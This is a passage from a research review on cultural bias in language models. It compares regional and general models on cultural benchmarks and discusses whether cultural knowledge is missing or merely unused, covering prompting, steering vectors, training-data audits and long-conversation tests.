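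Agarwal and colleagues tested whether this matters in everyday use by asking 115 Indians to write three short essays, about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and a short email asking their boss for time off. Most participants saw autocomplete suggestions as they typed and could accept or ignore them. The researchers then used a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the assisted texts were to the unassisted ones.

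| Source of suggestions | Participants | Average similarity to unaided texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 0.559 |
| Sarvam-M | 29 | 0.575 |
| Sarvam-M, told that the user is Indian | 26 | 0.578 |

Texts written with Sarvam-M were closer to unaided Indian writing by only 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.029). That range is probably too narrow, because the analysis allowed for differences between the four tasks but apparently not between writers. The paper does not report how similar the unaided texts were to one another, so it is unclear how much of the AI's effect on people's writing the 0.016 difference would undo.

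When participants wrote about food or public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

After the researchers told Sarvam-M that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but it still wrote like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Agarwal and colleagues therefore describe the improvement as superficial, but it is large for someone who wants the name of a dish. The texts as a whole may have changed so little because people already knew their favourite food and ignored the suggestion of pizza. The experiment did not test GPT-4o with the same instruction, so it can't show whether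 an Indian model has any advantage once the prompt names the country.

### Japanese models that improved a lot

Further training in Japanese had a much larger effect. The Swallow models are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral that were further pretrained and instruction-tuned in Japanese. Guo and colleagues tested them on CARE's 150 Japanese test questions, and GPT-4o again rated the answers from 1 to 10. They also tuned the three smallest Swallow models on native speakers' ratings from CARE.

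| Model | Original | Swallow version | Swallow version tuned on CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.63 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma2-9B | 5.09 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.34 | 3.41 | 3.81 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 5.82 | 7.30 | – |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.85 | 6.73 | – |
| Mistral-8×7B | 3.06 | 4.76 | – |

Japanese training added between 0.9 and 3.1 points. According to the paper, preference tuning then added 0.2 to 0.4 points, although Gemma gained only 0.1. Japanese training closed 42% of the small Llama's gap to a perfect score, while tuning the original model on CARE alone closed less than 7%.

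It is unclear how much of this improvement is cultural knowledge. The small Llama gained at least 2.4 points in all five of CARE's categories, as one would expect if it had mainly learned to write better Japanese. Gemma started with higher scores, and its gains varied more by category. The 9-billion-parameter version gained 2.8 points on literacy, which covers proverbs and slang, but only 0.7 on everyday commonsense. The 27-billion-parameter version gained 2.2 points on literacy and nothing on social norms. Gemma evidently learned more from Japanese text about the language and named entities than about how people behave.

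Regional training also partly made up for smaller model size. The Swallow version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored higher than the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma, but no Swallow model came close to GPT-4o's 8.27.

### Thai, Nordic and Korean models

Continued pretraining doesn't always work this well. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources in six languages. The table compares small models' scores on the test in their target language with the scores of Llama3-8B, which is about the same size, and GPT-4o.

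| Test | Regional model | Its score | Llama3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 47.1% | 72.7% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4% | 62.4% | 95.1% |
| Korean | Exaone3-7.8B | 44.8% | 37.9% | 87.6% |
| French | Ministral-8B | 86.7% | 81.9% | 98.1% |
| Chinese | Qwen2-7B | 85.3% | 45.9% | 81.7% |

Typhoon and the Nordic model were both built from Llama3-8B by continued pretraining, but neither model beat Llama on its own home test. The other three come from companies that trained their own models, and all three beat Llama on their home tests. Exaone did so in Korean even though its average across the six languages was lower than Llama's. Qwen's lead in Chinese is the largest, but its developers also use this set of exam questions to evaluate their models, so they may have trained it with such exams in mind.

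A larger Korean model, Naver's HyperClovaX, scored 71.7% on the Korean test. That was about 14 points above the French Mistral-123B and 16 above the Chinese Qwen2-72B, but 16 points below GPT-4o.

Chae and colleagues also asked native speakers to rate answers to questions about local customs from 1 to 5, without telling them which model wrote each answer. In Thai, they rated Typhoon 3.0 for fluency and Llama 1.0, but for cultural fit they rated Typhoon 3.0 and Llama 3.5. These ratings are rough because only 15 people took part across all the languages. Still, Typhoon is a clear example of a model that learned to write better without becoming more familiar with the culture.

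The further training also appears to have weakened Llama's safety training without replacing it. When Chae and colleagues used adversarial prompts to try to get harmful answers, they succeeded in 15.6% of attempts with Llama3-8B, and two to three times as often with Typhoon and the Nordic model.

### Southeast Asia

A newer project has reported larger gains. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models for Southeast Asian languages, both built from Nemotron models made by the American company Nvidia. Their cultural score comes mainly from *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of cultural reasoning that 27 native speakers helped annotate. AI Singapore adjusts the scores so that random guessing scores 0.

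| Language | Nemotron 120B | SEA-LION 120B | Nemotron 30B | SEA-LION 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Filipino | 53.1 | 71.7 | 52.2 | 65.4 |
| Indonesian | 48.8 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| Malay | 41.5 | 54.9 | 31.9 | 45.4 |
| Tamil | 18.8 | 47.5 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| Thai | 50.2 | 62.0 | 50.7 | 49.0 |
| Vietnamese | 35.5 | 50.8 | 39.5 | 50.3 |

The larger SEA-LION model improved in all seven languages, by 21 points on average. The smaller one improved by 4 points on average but got worse in Tamil and Thai. It scored no higher on average than Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a newer Nvidia model that AI Singapore merged into it at the end.

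These results make it doubtful that the amount of local text decides the outcome. Continued pretraining used 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smaller model and only 33.5 billion for the larger one. The continued pretraining data contained no dedicated Filipino text, although the later instruction data did include Filipino. The larger model's Filipino score still rose as much as its Indonesian score.

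Some of the improvement may also have come from another model. After continued pretraining, AI Singapore had each model write answers and used a much larger general-purpose model, Nemotron, with 550 billion parameters, to correct them word by word. The report gives no cultural scores from before this stage, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from Southeast Asian text and how much came from Nemotron.

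AI Singapore identified one obstacle that more text does not remove. Nemotron's tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens the model reads, produces about five times as many tokens for Tamil, Khmer and Lao as AI Singapore's earlier tokenizer did. The same number of training tokens therefore covers much less text in those languages.

### Latin America and the Arab world

A regional model has so far done about as well as general ones on questions about Latin America. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia articles to generate more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about 20 countries. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, answered 82.0% of the Spanish-language questions about Latin America correctly. GPT-4.1-mini scored 81.5%, and Mistral's medium and large models scored 83.9%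 and 85.4%.

PatagonIA also did better on questions about Spain (86.9%) than on questions about its own region, a gap of 4.9 points compared with 2.2 for the large Mistral model. But the questions test facts that Wikipedia already covers, so they may not measure the unwritten local knowledge that a regional developer is best placed to add.

Latam-GPT should provide a better test. Its developers continued pretraining Llama 3.1 70B on 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English text, much of it from Latin American countries. Because Llama 3.1 70B is public, researchers can compare the two models to measure what the regional text added. Karmim and colleagues had not yet included results for Latam-GPT.

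The evidence for Arabic is unfavourable to models built for one language, since Jais had lower starting scores than a Qwen model of similar size on both of Liang and colleagues' tests. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) treats fluency and cultural alignment as separate abilities, partly because of the Indian results.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of how language affects access to cultural knowledge, could include only a few regional models because strong open-weight models adapted to a language other than English are scarce. The Indian results may soon be out of date. Agarwal and colleagues tested no Indian model above 24 billion parameters, and they note that Sarvam, which makes Sarvam-M, is already building much larger models.

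### Chinese and American models

China's large companies have trained their own models from the start, so comparing them with American models comes closer to showing what a fully domestic model is like. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to two versions each of ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot. Each company's models largely reflected the norms, values and ways of thinking of its home country.

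Tan and colleagues then tested whether this affects people's work. In an experiment, users produced more useful ideas, but not more original ones, when the model came from their own culture. The benefit appeared in tasks about a local problem but not in global ones. The researchers attribute it to psychological flow, meaning people became more absorbed in the work. A field study using reports from employees and their supervisors gave similar results, although employees who choose a domestic model may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

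This is better evidence for a domestic model than the Indian writing experiment, because it concerns the quality of people's work and not just how similar their texts are. It also suggests that someone designing a product for the world market would gain nothing from a cultural match. A match might matter less with models newer than ChatGPT 3.5 and ErnieBot 4, which the study used.

Findings differ on whether a model's origin matters more than the language of the prompt. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries where their developers work, and that changing the prompt's language generally makes no significant difference. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) found that GPT's answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese and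 more independent and analytic in English. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, the answers of Baidu's ERNIE also shifted with the language.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. Lu and colleagues studied how people see themselves and reason, while the debate study used Hofstede's cultural dimensions. A model developed in China can also match the country poorly, as Qwen did on the importance of God.

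### Why the Japanese and Indian results differ

Agarwal and colleagues blame the Indian models' training data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Indian languages and added little text by native writers. A model can learn a good deal of Hindi from such data but almost nothing about India, because the translated questions are still about topics like Thanksgiving dinner. Swallow's continued pretraining used Japanese text, which presumably contains much more about Japan.

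The stage of training may also matter, because a small set of fine-tuning examples has to outweigh what the model learned from a vast amount of mostly Western text. This can't be the whole explanation, since Typhoon and the Nordic model had continued pretraining and did not improve on their home tests. Krutrim-2, which Agarwal and colleagues believe an Indian company pretrained from scratch, also still leaned toward American opinion.

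Another possibility is that the Swallow results don't measure values. CARE leaves out divisive topics, so a model that knows Japanese customs can do well on it even if it gives American opinions on religion or authority. The difference between knowledge and values doesn't explain the Indian models' poor results on CulturalBench and NormAd, however, since both test knowledge of customs.

The language of the test probably explains more. Guo and colleagues asked their questions in Japanese, where the original Llama was weak, so better Japanese alone could raise its score a lot. Most of the Indian results come from questions in English, which the original models already understood well. The gains in Hindi also appeared on American questions.

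Nobody appears to have run the corresponding check on Swallow by asking it in Japanese about other countries. If its scores rose as much on questions about Germany as on questions about Japan, most of the gain would come from better Japanese. Gemma's uneven improvement suggests that at least some of the gain comes from knowledge of Japan.

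## Whether cultural knowledge is missing or unused

A model that gives a Japanese user an American answer may never have learned the Japanese one, or it may have learned it and not used it. A sentence in the prompt or a small adjustment inside the model can draw out knowledge that is already there. Adding missing knowledge takes much more work, because someone has to collect new data and train the model on it.

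Some results so far suggest that models have cultural knowledge they don't use, and others suggest that they lack it. Naming Jordan in the prompt brought GPT-4o most of the way to Jordanian values without any training, but continued pretraining on Japanese text raised scores far more than tuning on a few hundred ratings did.

### Answers that depend on a cue

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. They call this kind of difference the explicit-implicit localization gap, which is a model's accuracy when an English prompt names the country minus its accuracy when the question's language is the only hint.

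They measured the gap for seven models, using Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question offered one American and one local answer, such as two first names or two cities. The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points. It was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion-parameter version. For Aya 8B, which its developers built to be multilingual, it was 68 points in Bengali. Putting one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed most of the gap.

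Some of this gap comes from the questions. Nobody can say which first name is common "here" without knowing the country, and once the prompt mentions Turkey, choosing a Turkish city over an American one takes little knowledge. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions when the prompt gave no country, which seems sensible. The questions taken from CulturalBench are a better test of cultural knowledge, and on those, naming the country raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's score by only 11 points, compared with 57 on the city questions.

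In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions that people might actually ask, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", in 12 languages and without mentioning a country. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared 50% of the time. It should have appeared 26% of the time, because it is sometimes also the local answer. In 17.5% of responses, the models gave the correct local answer but unnecessarily added the American one. In 6.5%, they gave the American answer instead of the local one.

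The best evidence that models have local knowledge but don't use it comes from comparing them before and after instruction tuning. In every model family, the tuned version gave more American answers than its base model. Tuned models listed more answers per question, and the American one was usually on the list. Tuning is unlikely to have removed local knowledge such as the emergency number.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also named the country in the prompt and examined the remaining errors. Among strong models, the more accurate ones had a larger share of errors that were American answers. They conclude that missing knowledge is not the only reason models default to American answers. This is less convincing, because a model that lacks the end date of Bolivia's tax year might well give the American date instead.

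### Steering vectors

Researchers can also supply the cue inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Veselovsky and colleagues changed these numbers in four steps:

1. They ran questions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and recorded the activations at one layer.
2. They ran the same questions without that sentence and recorded the activations again.
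3. They subtracted the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector.
4. They added a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model answered questions that did not mention Turkey.

If h stands for the activations, v for the steering vector and α for its strength, the calculation is:

v = average of h with the country − average of h without it

new h = h + α × v

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If the average activations are (0.9, 0.2) with the country and (0.3, 0.4) without it, then v is the difference, (0.6, −0.2). With α at 2, adding 2v to activations of (0.1, 0.5) gives (1.3, 0.1).

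Steering doesn't change the model's weights, and it uses the same vector for every question, so the vector can't contain the answers. If steering helps, the model must already have contained knowledge it wasn't using. The table shows how often the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chose the local answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Questions | No country | Steered | Country named | Share of gap closed by steering |
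|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 79.7% | 100% | 65% |
| First names | 60.7% | 73.7% | 90.9% | 43% |
| Cultural questions written by OpenAI's o1 | 55.7% | 60.6% | 78.6% | 21% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 16% |

Steering closed the least of the gap on the questions that test culture most directly. A vector computed only from the first-name questions did just as well on CulturalBench, so the vectors seem to push the model toward local answers in general. A vector averaged from other countries still raised the share of local answers for Russia from 55% to 69%, although naming Russia raised it to 86%. Because one option was always American, Veselovsky and colleagues checked whether such a vector only pushed the model away from American answers. They saw a similar improvement with options from several cultures.

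Naming the country, then, works better than steering for getting the right answer. The case for steering is stronger in creative writing. When the prompt named the country, the models' stories became more alike and more stereotyped. Steered stories stayed almost as varied as those written without a cue, and a language model judge rated them more faithful to the culture than the prompted ones.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built their vectors with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations into more interpretable features. One feature in Gemma 2 responds to olives and olive oil, and is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. They combined the features that best distinguish a country into a vector, then compared text steered with that vector to text from a prompt that said "I am from" the country.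 Judges found the steered text more faithful in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text more faithful in 24%. The steered text contained rarer cultural details in 53% of comparisons, against 17% for the prompted text.

The results varied a good deal by country. Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons against the prompt for Thailand and lost 3, but it won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt. When the researchers both steered the model and named Egypt, the combination won 13 comparisons and lost 5.

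A model can't mention a little-known Thai festival it has never encountered, so the rarer details suggest unused knowledge. But the judges were language models, and they might also have counted a festival the model made up as rare. The comparison was also easy, since "I am from" was among the weakest wordings in Wedgwood's test. Khanuja and colleagues included only the 22 countries with at least 500 statements in an existing collection of cultural knowledge, and none of these is in sub-Saharan Africa. The experiment therefore covers places people have written a lot about, where models are most likely to have unused knowledge.

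Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, trained the vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of computing it from averages, and left the model unchanged. They tested a very small model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and asked each question with and without naming the country. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy, averaged over three Portuguese-speaking countries and four Arabic-speaking countries or regions.

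| Language and prompt | Before | With the trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, country named | 26.2% | 44.0% |
| Portuguese, no country | 21.9% | 38.2% |
| Arabic, country named | 21.7% | 24.7% |
| Arabic, no country | 18.9% | 22.5% |

In Portuguese, the explicit-implicit gap grew from 4.3 to 5.8 points and shrank only relative to the model's higher accuracy, although the paper reports that the method consistently closes the gap. The model got most questions wrong even when the prompt named the country, so the lack of a cue was not its main problem. Its free-form answers to Portuguese questions that didn't name a country also hardly changed, with the average rating going from 5.22 to 5.23 out of 10. Much of the 16-point gain may therefore come from getting better at picking an option. Google's Gemini wrote the reference answers, so the test measures agreement with Gemini's descriptions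 of each culture.

Steering a model toward local answers might make it worse at applying what it learned in English, though *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) found that this conflict is at least partly avoidable. It reports that the vectors for the two purposes are nearly perpendicular in a model's deeper layers, where changing one has little effect on the other.

### Twelve examples from one country

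Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether examples from one Arab country help a model answer questions about the others. The test set had about 3,200 statements about daily life in 13 countries, and each statement had one correct and two incorrect endings. They gave each model 12 examples from one country, either in the prompt or through DITTO, a tuning method that treats the examples as better than the model's own attempts.

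With DITTO, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 18 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 23 points for Gemma 2 9B. Two models built for Arabic, ALLaM and SILMA, started at about 70% and gained around 1 point or less. The researchers conclude that cultural knowledge transfers between Arab countries. They then repeated the experiment with examples from two Indonesian provinces and the United States. The table shows accuracy on the questions about Arab countries.

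| Source of the 12 examples | Qwen, in the prompt | Qwen, DITTO | ALLaM, in the prompt | ALLaM, DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.7% | 51.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| One Arab country (average of 13) | 69.3% | 69.2% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Aceh, Indonesia | 69.1% | 67.2% | 65.6% | 72.6% |
| Papua, Indonesia | 71.1% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| United States | 68.7% | 69.9% | 65.6% | 73.3% |

American examples helped Qwen about as much as Arab ones, and ALLaM did better with the American ones. Almheiri and colleagues take this as a sign that cultural common sense carries over even between distant cultures. They note that 7 of the 12 American examples did not conflict with Arab values or were not specific to the United States.

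A simpler explanation is that the examples taught the models how to do the task. Several other results support it:

- Gemma started at 34.6%, when guessing among three options gives 33.3%. A model that knew anything about Arab customs and understood the task should have done better than that.
- The researchers also scored the models by which ending they considered most probable, which doesn't require choosing a letter. On that measure, the average change was between −1.3 and +3.5 points, depending on the model and method.
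- Tuning Qwen on 100 examples instead of 12 gave an average of 70.7%, hardly more than 69.2%, although the two sets of test questions differed slightly. Someone learning about a culture should benefit from eight times as many examples.
- Food and idioms, which depend heavily on particular facts, were among the topics that improved least.

The second point is weaker than it looks, because all four models stayed close to guessing on that measure, which may be a poor test. Twelve examples can't have supplied the answers to hundreds of other questions, so Qwen must already have had many of them. But the format, rather than a Western bias, may have kept it from giving those answers. A control using 12 examples in the same format, about something unrelated to culture, would have helped test this.

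Relevant content does seem to matter when the questions are about values. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) put five survey answers from a country into the prompt before asking another survey question. With Llama 3 8B and American values, this improved the answers to 73% of the questions the model had sometimes got wrong and worsened them for 18%. Examples worded like the test question worked better than random ones.

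This differs from drawing out stored knowledge because the prompt supplies much of the answer. In one case, the examples included a lack of confidence in parliament and the press, and the model inferred a lack of confidence in the government. Some improvement would have happened by chance, because Choenni and Shutova retested only questions with at least one wrong answer in ten tries. Still, the method suits a developer who has a country's survey results but no budget for training.

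### How much culture the training data contain

Prompting and steering can only work with what a model has learned. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Culture Funnel* that researchers too readily assume models have the cultural knowledge they need. They used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of text from public datasets by cultural content, subject, task, place and language.

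| Dataset | Use | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| ShareLM | Conversations between users and chatbots | 23.9% |
| Aya Dataset | Instruction tuning, written by native speakers | 68.0% |

The preference data contain a larger share of cultural content than the instruction data, although the paper describes a consistent decline from each stage to the next. The instruction data's share is probably lower because 42% of the labelled instruction data are about mathematics. Within the humanities and arts, the share does fall at each stage, from 88% in pretraining to 49% in instruction data, 36% in preference data and 26% in reasoning data (the last figure comes from only 73 examples).

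The drop in cultural content after pretraining comes partly from how Sahu and colleagues labelled the data. They labelled whole documents from the pretraining data but only the users' side of the later datasets, and a long web page is much more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. Comparing the later datasets with ShareLM is fairer because they labelled only requests in both. About 24% of the real users' messages in ShareLM had cultural content, twice the share in the instruction data and about 30 times the share in the reasoning data.

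The label is also loose enough to cover a request to translate a line about a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural, so small differences between datasets mean little.

Taken at face value, the audit fits unused knowledge better than missing knowledge for much of the world. Pretraining data contain a lot of cultural material, but the later training stages give a model little practice in using it. Knowledge may still be missing about some places, because the pretraining data cover them much less and so give a model less to learn from. In the Spanish pretraining text, 32% of the cultural passages with an identifiable place were about Spain and 4% were about Chile. Only one African and one South American location were among the 50 most common places in the pretraining sample.

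### Filtering the data or labelling it

Sahu and colleagues then used their labels in two training experiments with Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. In the first, they trained the finished model further on only the cultural examples, about 475,000 out of 3.1 million. In the second, they started from the version without instruction tuning and trained it on all 3.1 million examples, once with the labels and once without. In the run with labels, they left them off half of the prompts so that the model would learn to infer them.

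The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The baseline is the finished model in the first experiment and the model trained on the same data without labels in the second.

| Test | Further training on cultural examples only | Labels added to all the data |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (judging behaviour in a story) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday local facts) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (avoiding social stereotypes) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
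| MGSM (mathematics) | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Global-MMLU (general knowledge) | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Training on the cultural examples alone produced almost no improvement and made the model worse at mathematics. As with the Indian models, the data may explain the failure, because the researchers created much of the dataset by translating English requests into 66 languages.

Labelling worked much better, but it added no facts about any culture. It improved scores on NormAd, where a model has to apply a norm, but not on BLEnD, where it has to know what people eat or play. We would expect this result if the labels helped the model use what it had already learned. The experiment therefore gives little support to the paper's subtitle, *You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*.

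It is unclear how much of the gain came from the cultural labels, because the model also received labels for subject, task, place and language. The labelled model scored 73.4% on NormAd, slightly above the finished Tiny Aya's 70.8%. On BBQ it scored 47.3%, far below the finished model's 67.0%.

### Rewriting the requests

In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) translated up to 10,000 English requests into each of 12 languages spoken in Europe, then had Google's Gemma 3 27B adapt their content to local life. In their example, a question about Thanksgiving dinner becomes one about Christmas in Germany in the German version. Gemma also wrote the answers, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these requests and answers.

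| Requests used in training | Global-MMLU | INCLUDE | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 52.5% | 47.0% | 56.2% |
| Translated, with more natural wording | 53.1% | 46.9% | 56.5% |
| Natural wording, adapted to the culture | 57.9% | 50.8% | 66.0% |
| Natural wording, made more difficult | 54.5% | 51.2% | 65.1% |

Cultural adaptation improved results by 7% on the Global-MMLU questions that depend on culture and by 2% on the others, which is good evidence that the content of the requests mattered. But the adapted requests also raised the mathematics score by almost 10 points, and harder requests helped just as much on INCLUDE's local exam questions. Part of the benefit must therefore have come from better training material in general.

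This method can give a small model knowledge it lacks, because the answers come from a model about four times as large. It can't supply knowledge that the larger model also lacks. Mora and colleagues did not test the method on languages with very little support in existing models, because they considered it obvious that it would fail there.

### Which biases fit which explanation

When models default to Western answers, they mostly have the local knowledge but don't use it. They add the American answer to a correct local one, and a single local word in the prompt can change which answer they choose. Models also know about large differences in values, such as how religious Jordanians are compared with Finns, since naming the country in the prompt brings these out. Prompts hardly bring out smaller differences, such as those between Canadians and Americans. Models may not have learned them,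 or the prompts may be too crude.

Knowledge of customs is partly unused and partly missing. On the CulturalBench questions above, Gemma chose correctly between two options 75.2% of the time when the question named no country and 86.0% when it named one. If a model has learned a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k) ÷ 2, so these scores correspond to k = 50% and k = 72%. Naming the country would then bring out the answers to another 22% of the questions and leave 28% unknown. The estimate is rough because a model that defaults to American customs does worse than guessing when no country is named, and because a better cue might bring out more answers.

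Everyday facts from places with little written material are the clearest case of missing knowledge. Naming the location often failed to produce Northern Nigerian answers in *DiSCo*, and changing the language did not help with the hardest regional questions in INCLUDE-2.0. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* reports that most models explained Igbo culture about equally badly in English and in Igbo, and concludes that the models have not learned it in any language. Preference tuning is unlikely to fix this, since Guo and colleagues found that it did little when a model started with almost no knowledge.

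A model can also recognise an answer in one question format and miss it in another. Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.0% on one type of multiple-choice question about Igbo culture but 46.1% on another. *MSQA* (2026), a test with 1,064 questions from local sources, treats factual knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for cultural alignment, because a model can have the facts and apply them badly.

A model may also be able to reach a fact in one language but not in another. To detect this, *The Masked Advantage* proposes measuring the difference between a model's ability in the local language and in English on questions about the region, then subtracting the same difference on questions that need no local knowledge. Suppose a model scores 10 points lower in Swahili than in English on questions about Kenya, but 25 points lower on general questions. After accounting for its weaker Swahili, the model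 has a 15-point advantage in Swahili at reaching what it knows about Kenya. A developer who looked only at the 10-point deficit would conclude that English was the better language for drawing out that knowledge, and would miss that the deficit came from the model's weak Swahili. The paper uses statistical estimates of ability instead of raw scores because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

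## Which gains last and how far they carry

A developer may bring out knowledge a model already has or add knowledge it lacks, but either improvement is useful only if it holds outside the experiment. Researchers can test this in five ways:

1. **New questions of the same kind.** Researchers run this test often, and most methods pass it at least partly. Fine-tuning on survey answers, for example, raised accuracy on survey questions left out of the training.
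2. **Different tasks.** A fair number of studies include such a test, with mixed results.
3. **Long conversations.** A few studies from 2025 and 2026 cover these, but none appears to test a prompt that names a country.
4. **Later training of the same model.** Nobody appears to have tuned a model for a culture, trained it further for another purpose, and then measured how much of the cultural gain was left.
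5. **Replacement by a new version.** Several studies compare versions, but none appears to follow a fix from one version to the next.

### From culture to proverbs and back

Proverbs draw on a community's shared experience, so a model that learns about Arab culture might also understand Arabic proverbs better. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Attia, Diab and Solorio, 2026) tested this and the reverse by using LoRA to fine-tune two models built for Arabic (ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B) and two multilingual ones (Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B).

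The researchers trained each model separately on each of five datasets of 800 to 1,000 examples. Two covered Arab culture (ArabCulture and Palm), one contained proverbs, and one contained poems with explanations. The fifth was a control with 980 questions about Arabic language and grammar. The researchers removed the proverbs from Palm so that models would not learn the tested skill from it.

The tests were multiple-choice questions on 150 Egyptian idioms, 198 proverbs and 180 points of culture from six countries. Attia and colleagues ran each test with three random seeds, which changed only the order of the answer options. They did not retrain the models, so the results don't show how much a second training run would differ. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the four models, in percentage points, with the published 95% confidence intervals.

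| Training data | Idioms | Proverbs | Cultural questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabCulture | +0.8 (−1.2 to +2.7) | −0.1 (−1.6 to +1.4) | −0.4 |
| Palm | +1.2 (−1.0 to +3.4) | −0.5 (−2.1 to +1.2) | +0.3 |
| Proverbs | +1.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) |
| Poetry | +2.3 (+0.4 to +4.3) | +1.0 (−0.6 to +2.6) | 0.0 (−1.5 to +1.5) |
| Control (language and grammar) | −2.4 | −0.8 | +2.4 |

Neither cultural set reliably helped with idioms or proverbs, and neither proverbs nor poetry helped with cultural questions. The intervals allow for a gain of two or three points, but not a large one. The cultural sets didn't raise scores even on the cultural questions, while the grammar questions raised them for all four models. Attia and colleagues suggest that general ability in Arabic limits these scores more than cultural knowledge does.

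The averages combine gains and losses. After training on Palm, accuracy on proverbs fell by 3.7 points for ALLaM and 3.0 for Fanar, but rose by 3.2 for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen. The two Arabic models had started at about 90%, so they probably knew most of the material already, and training on a small dataset may have disrupted that knowledge.

The gain from poetry to idioms is the only average effect that is statistically significant (p = 0.021), and there are several reasons to doubt it:

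- The researchers made eight such comparisons. If none of the effects were real, at least one would reach that p-value by chance roughly 16% of the time.
- Llama gained 6.9 points and the other three models much less. When the researchers trained on all 6,984 poems instead of 1,000, Llama scored below its untuned version, and the average gain across the four models shrank to 0.3 points.
- Attia and colleagues point to the control's loss on idioms as evidence that the poems' content mattered. But the control's scores can't come from the 150 idioms. One of them is 80.31%, which would be about 120.5 correct answers. All twelve scores fit a test of 325 questions, so the control models and the untuned models seem to have answered different sets.

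### Long conversations

Most tests of cultural bias use a single question and answer, so they don't measure whether a model remembers cultural details later in a conversation. For example, a user might mention early in a chat that their grandmother eats no meat on certain Buddhist holy days, then ask ten messages later for a menu for one of those days. The model would have to apply the restriction without a reminder.

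In *CulSTAR*, Zheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios of this kind for ten regions of East and Southeast Asia, with conversations of up to 20 turns in English or the local language. A language model played the user, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each reply respected the cultural constraints that applied to it. They tested the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and the regional model SEA-LION v4.

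Without further training, the models followed a constraint between 51% and 67% of the times it applied. Only 14% to 31% of constraints lasted five applicable turns without a violation. Despite its regional training, SEA-LION did no better than Qwen in either language setting.

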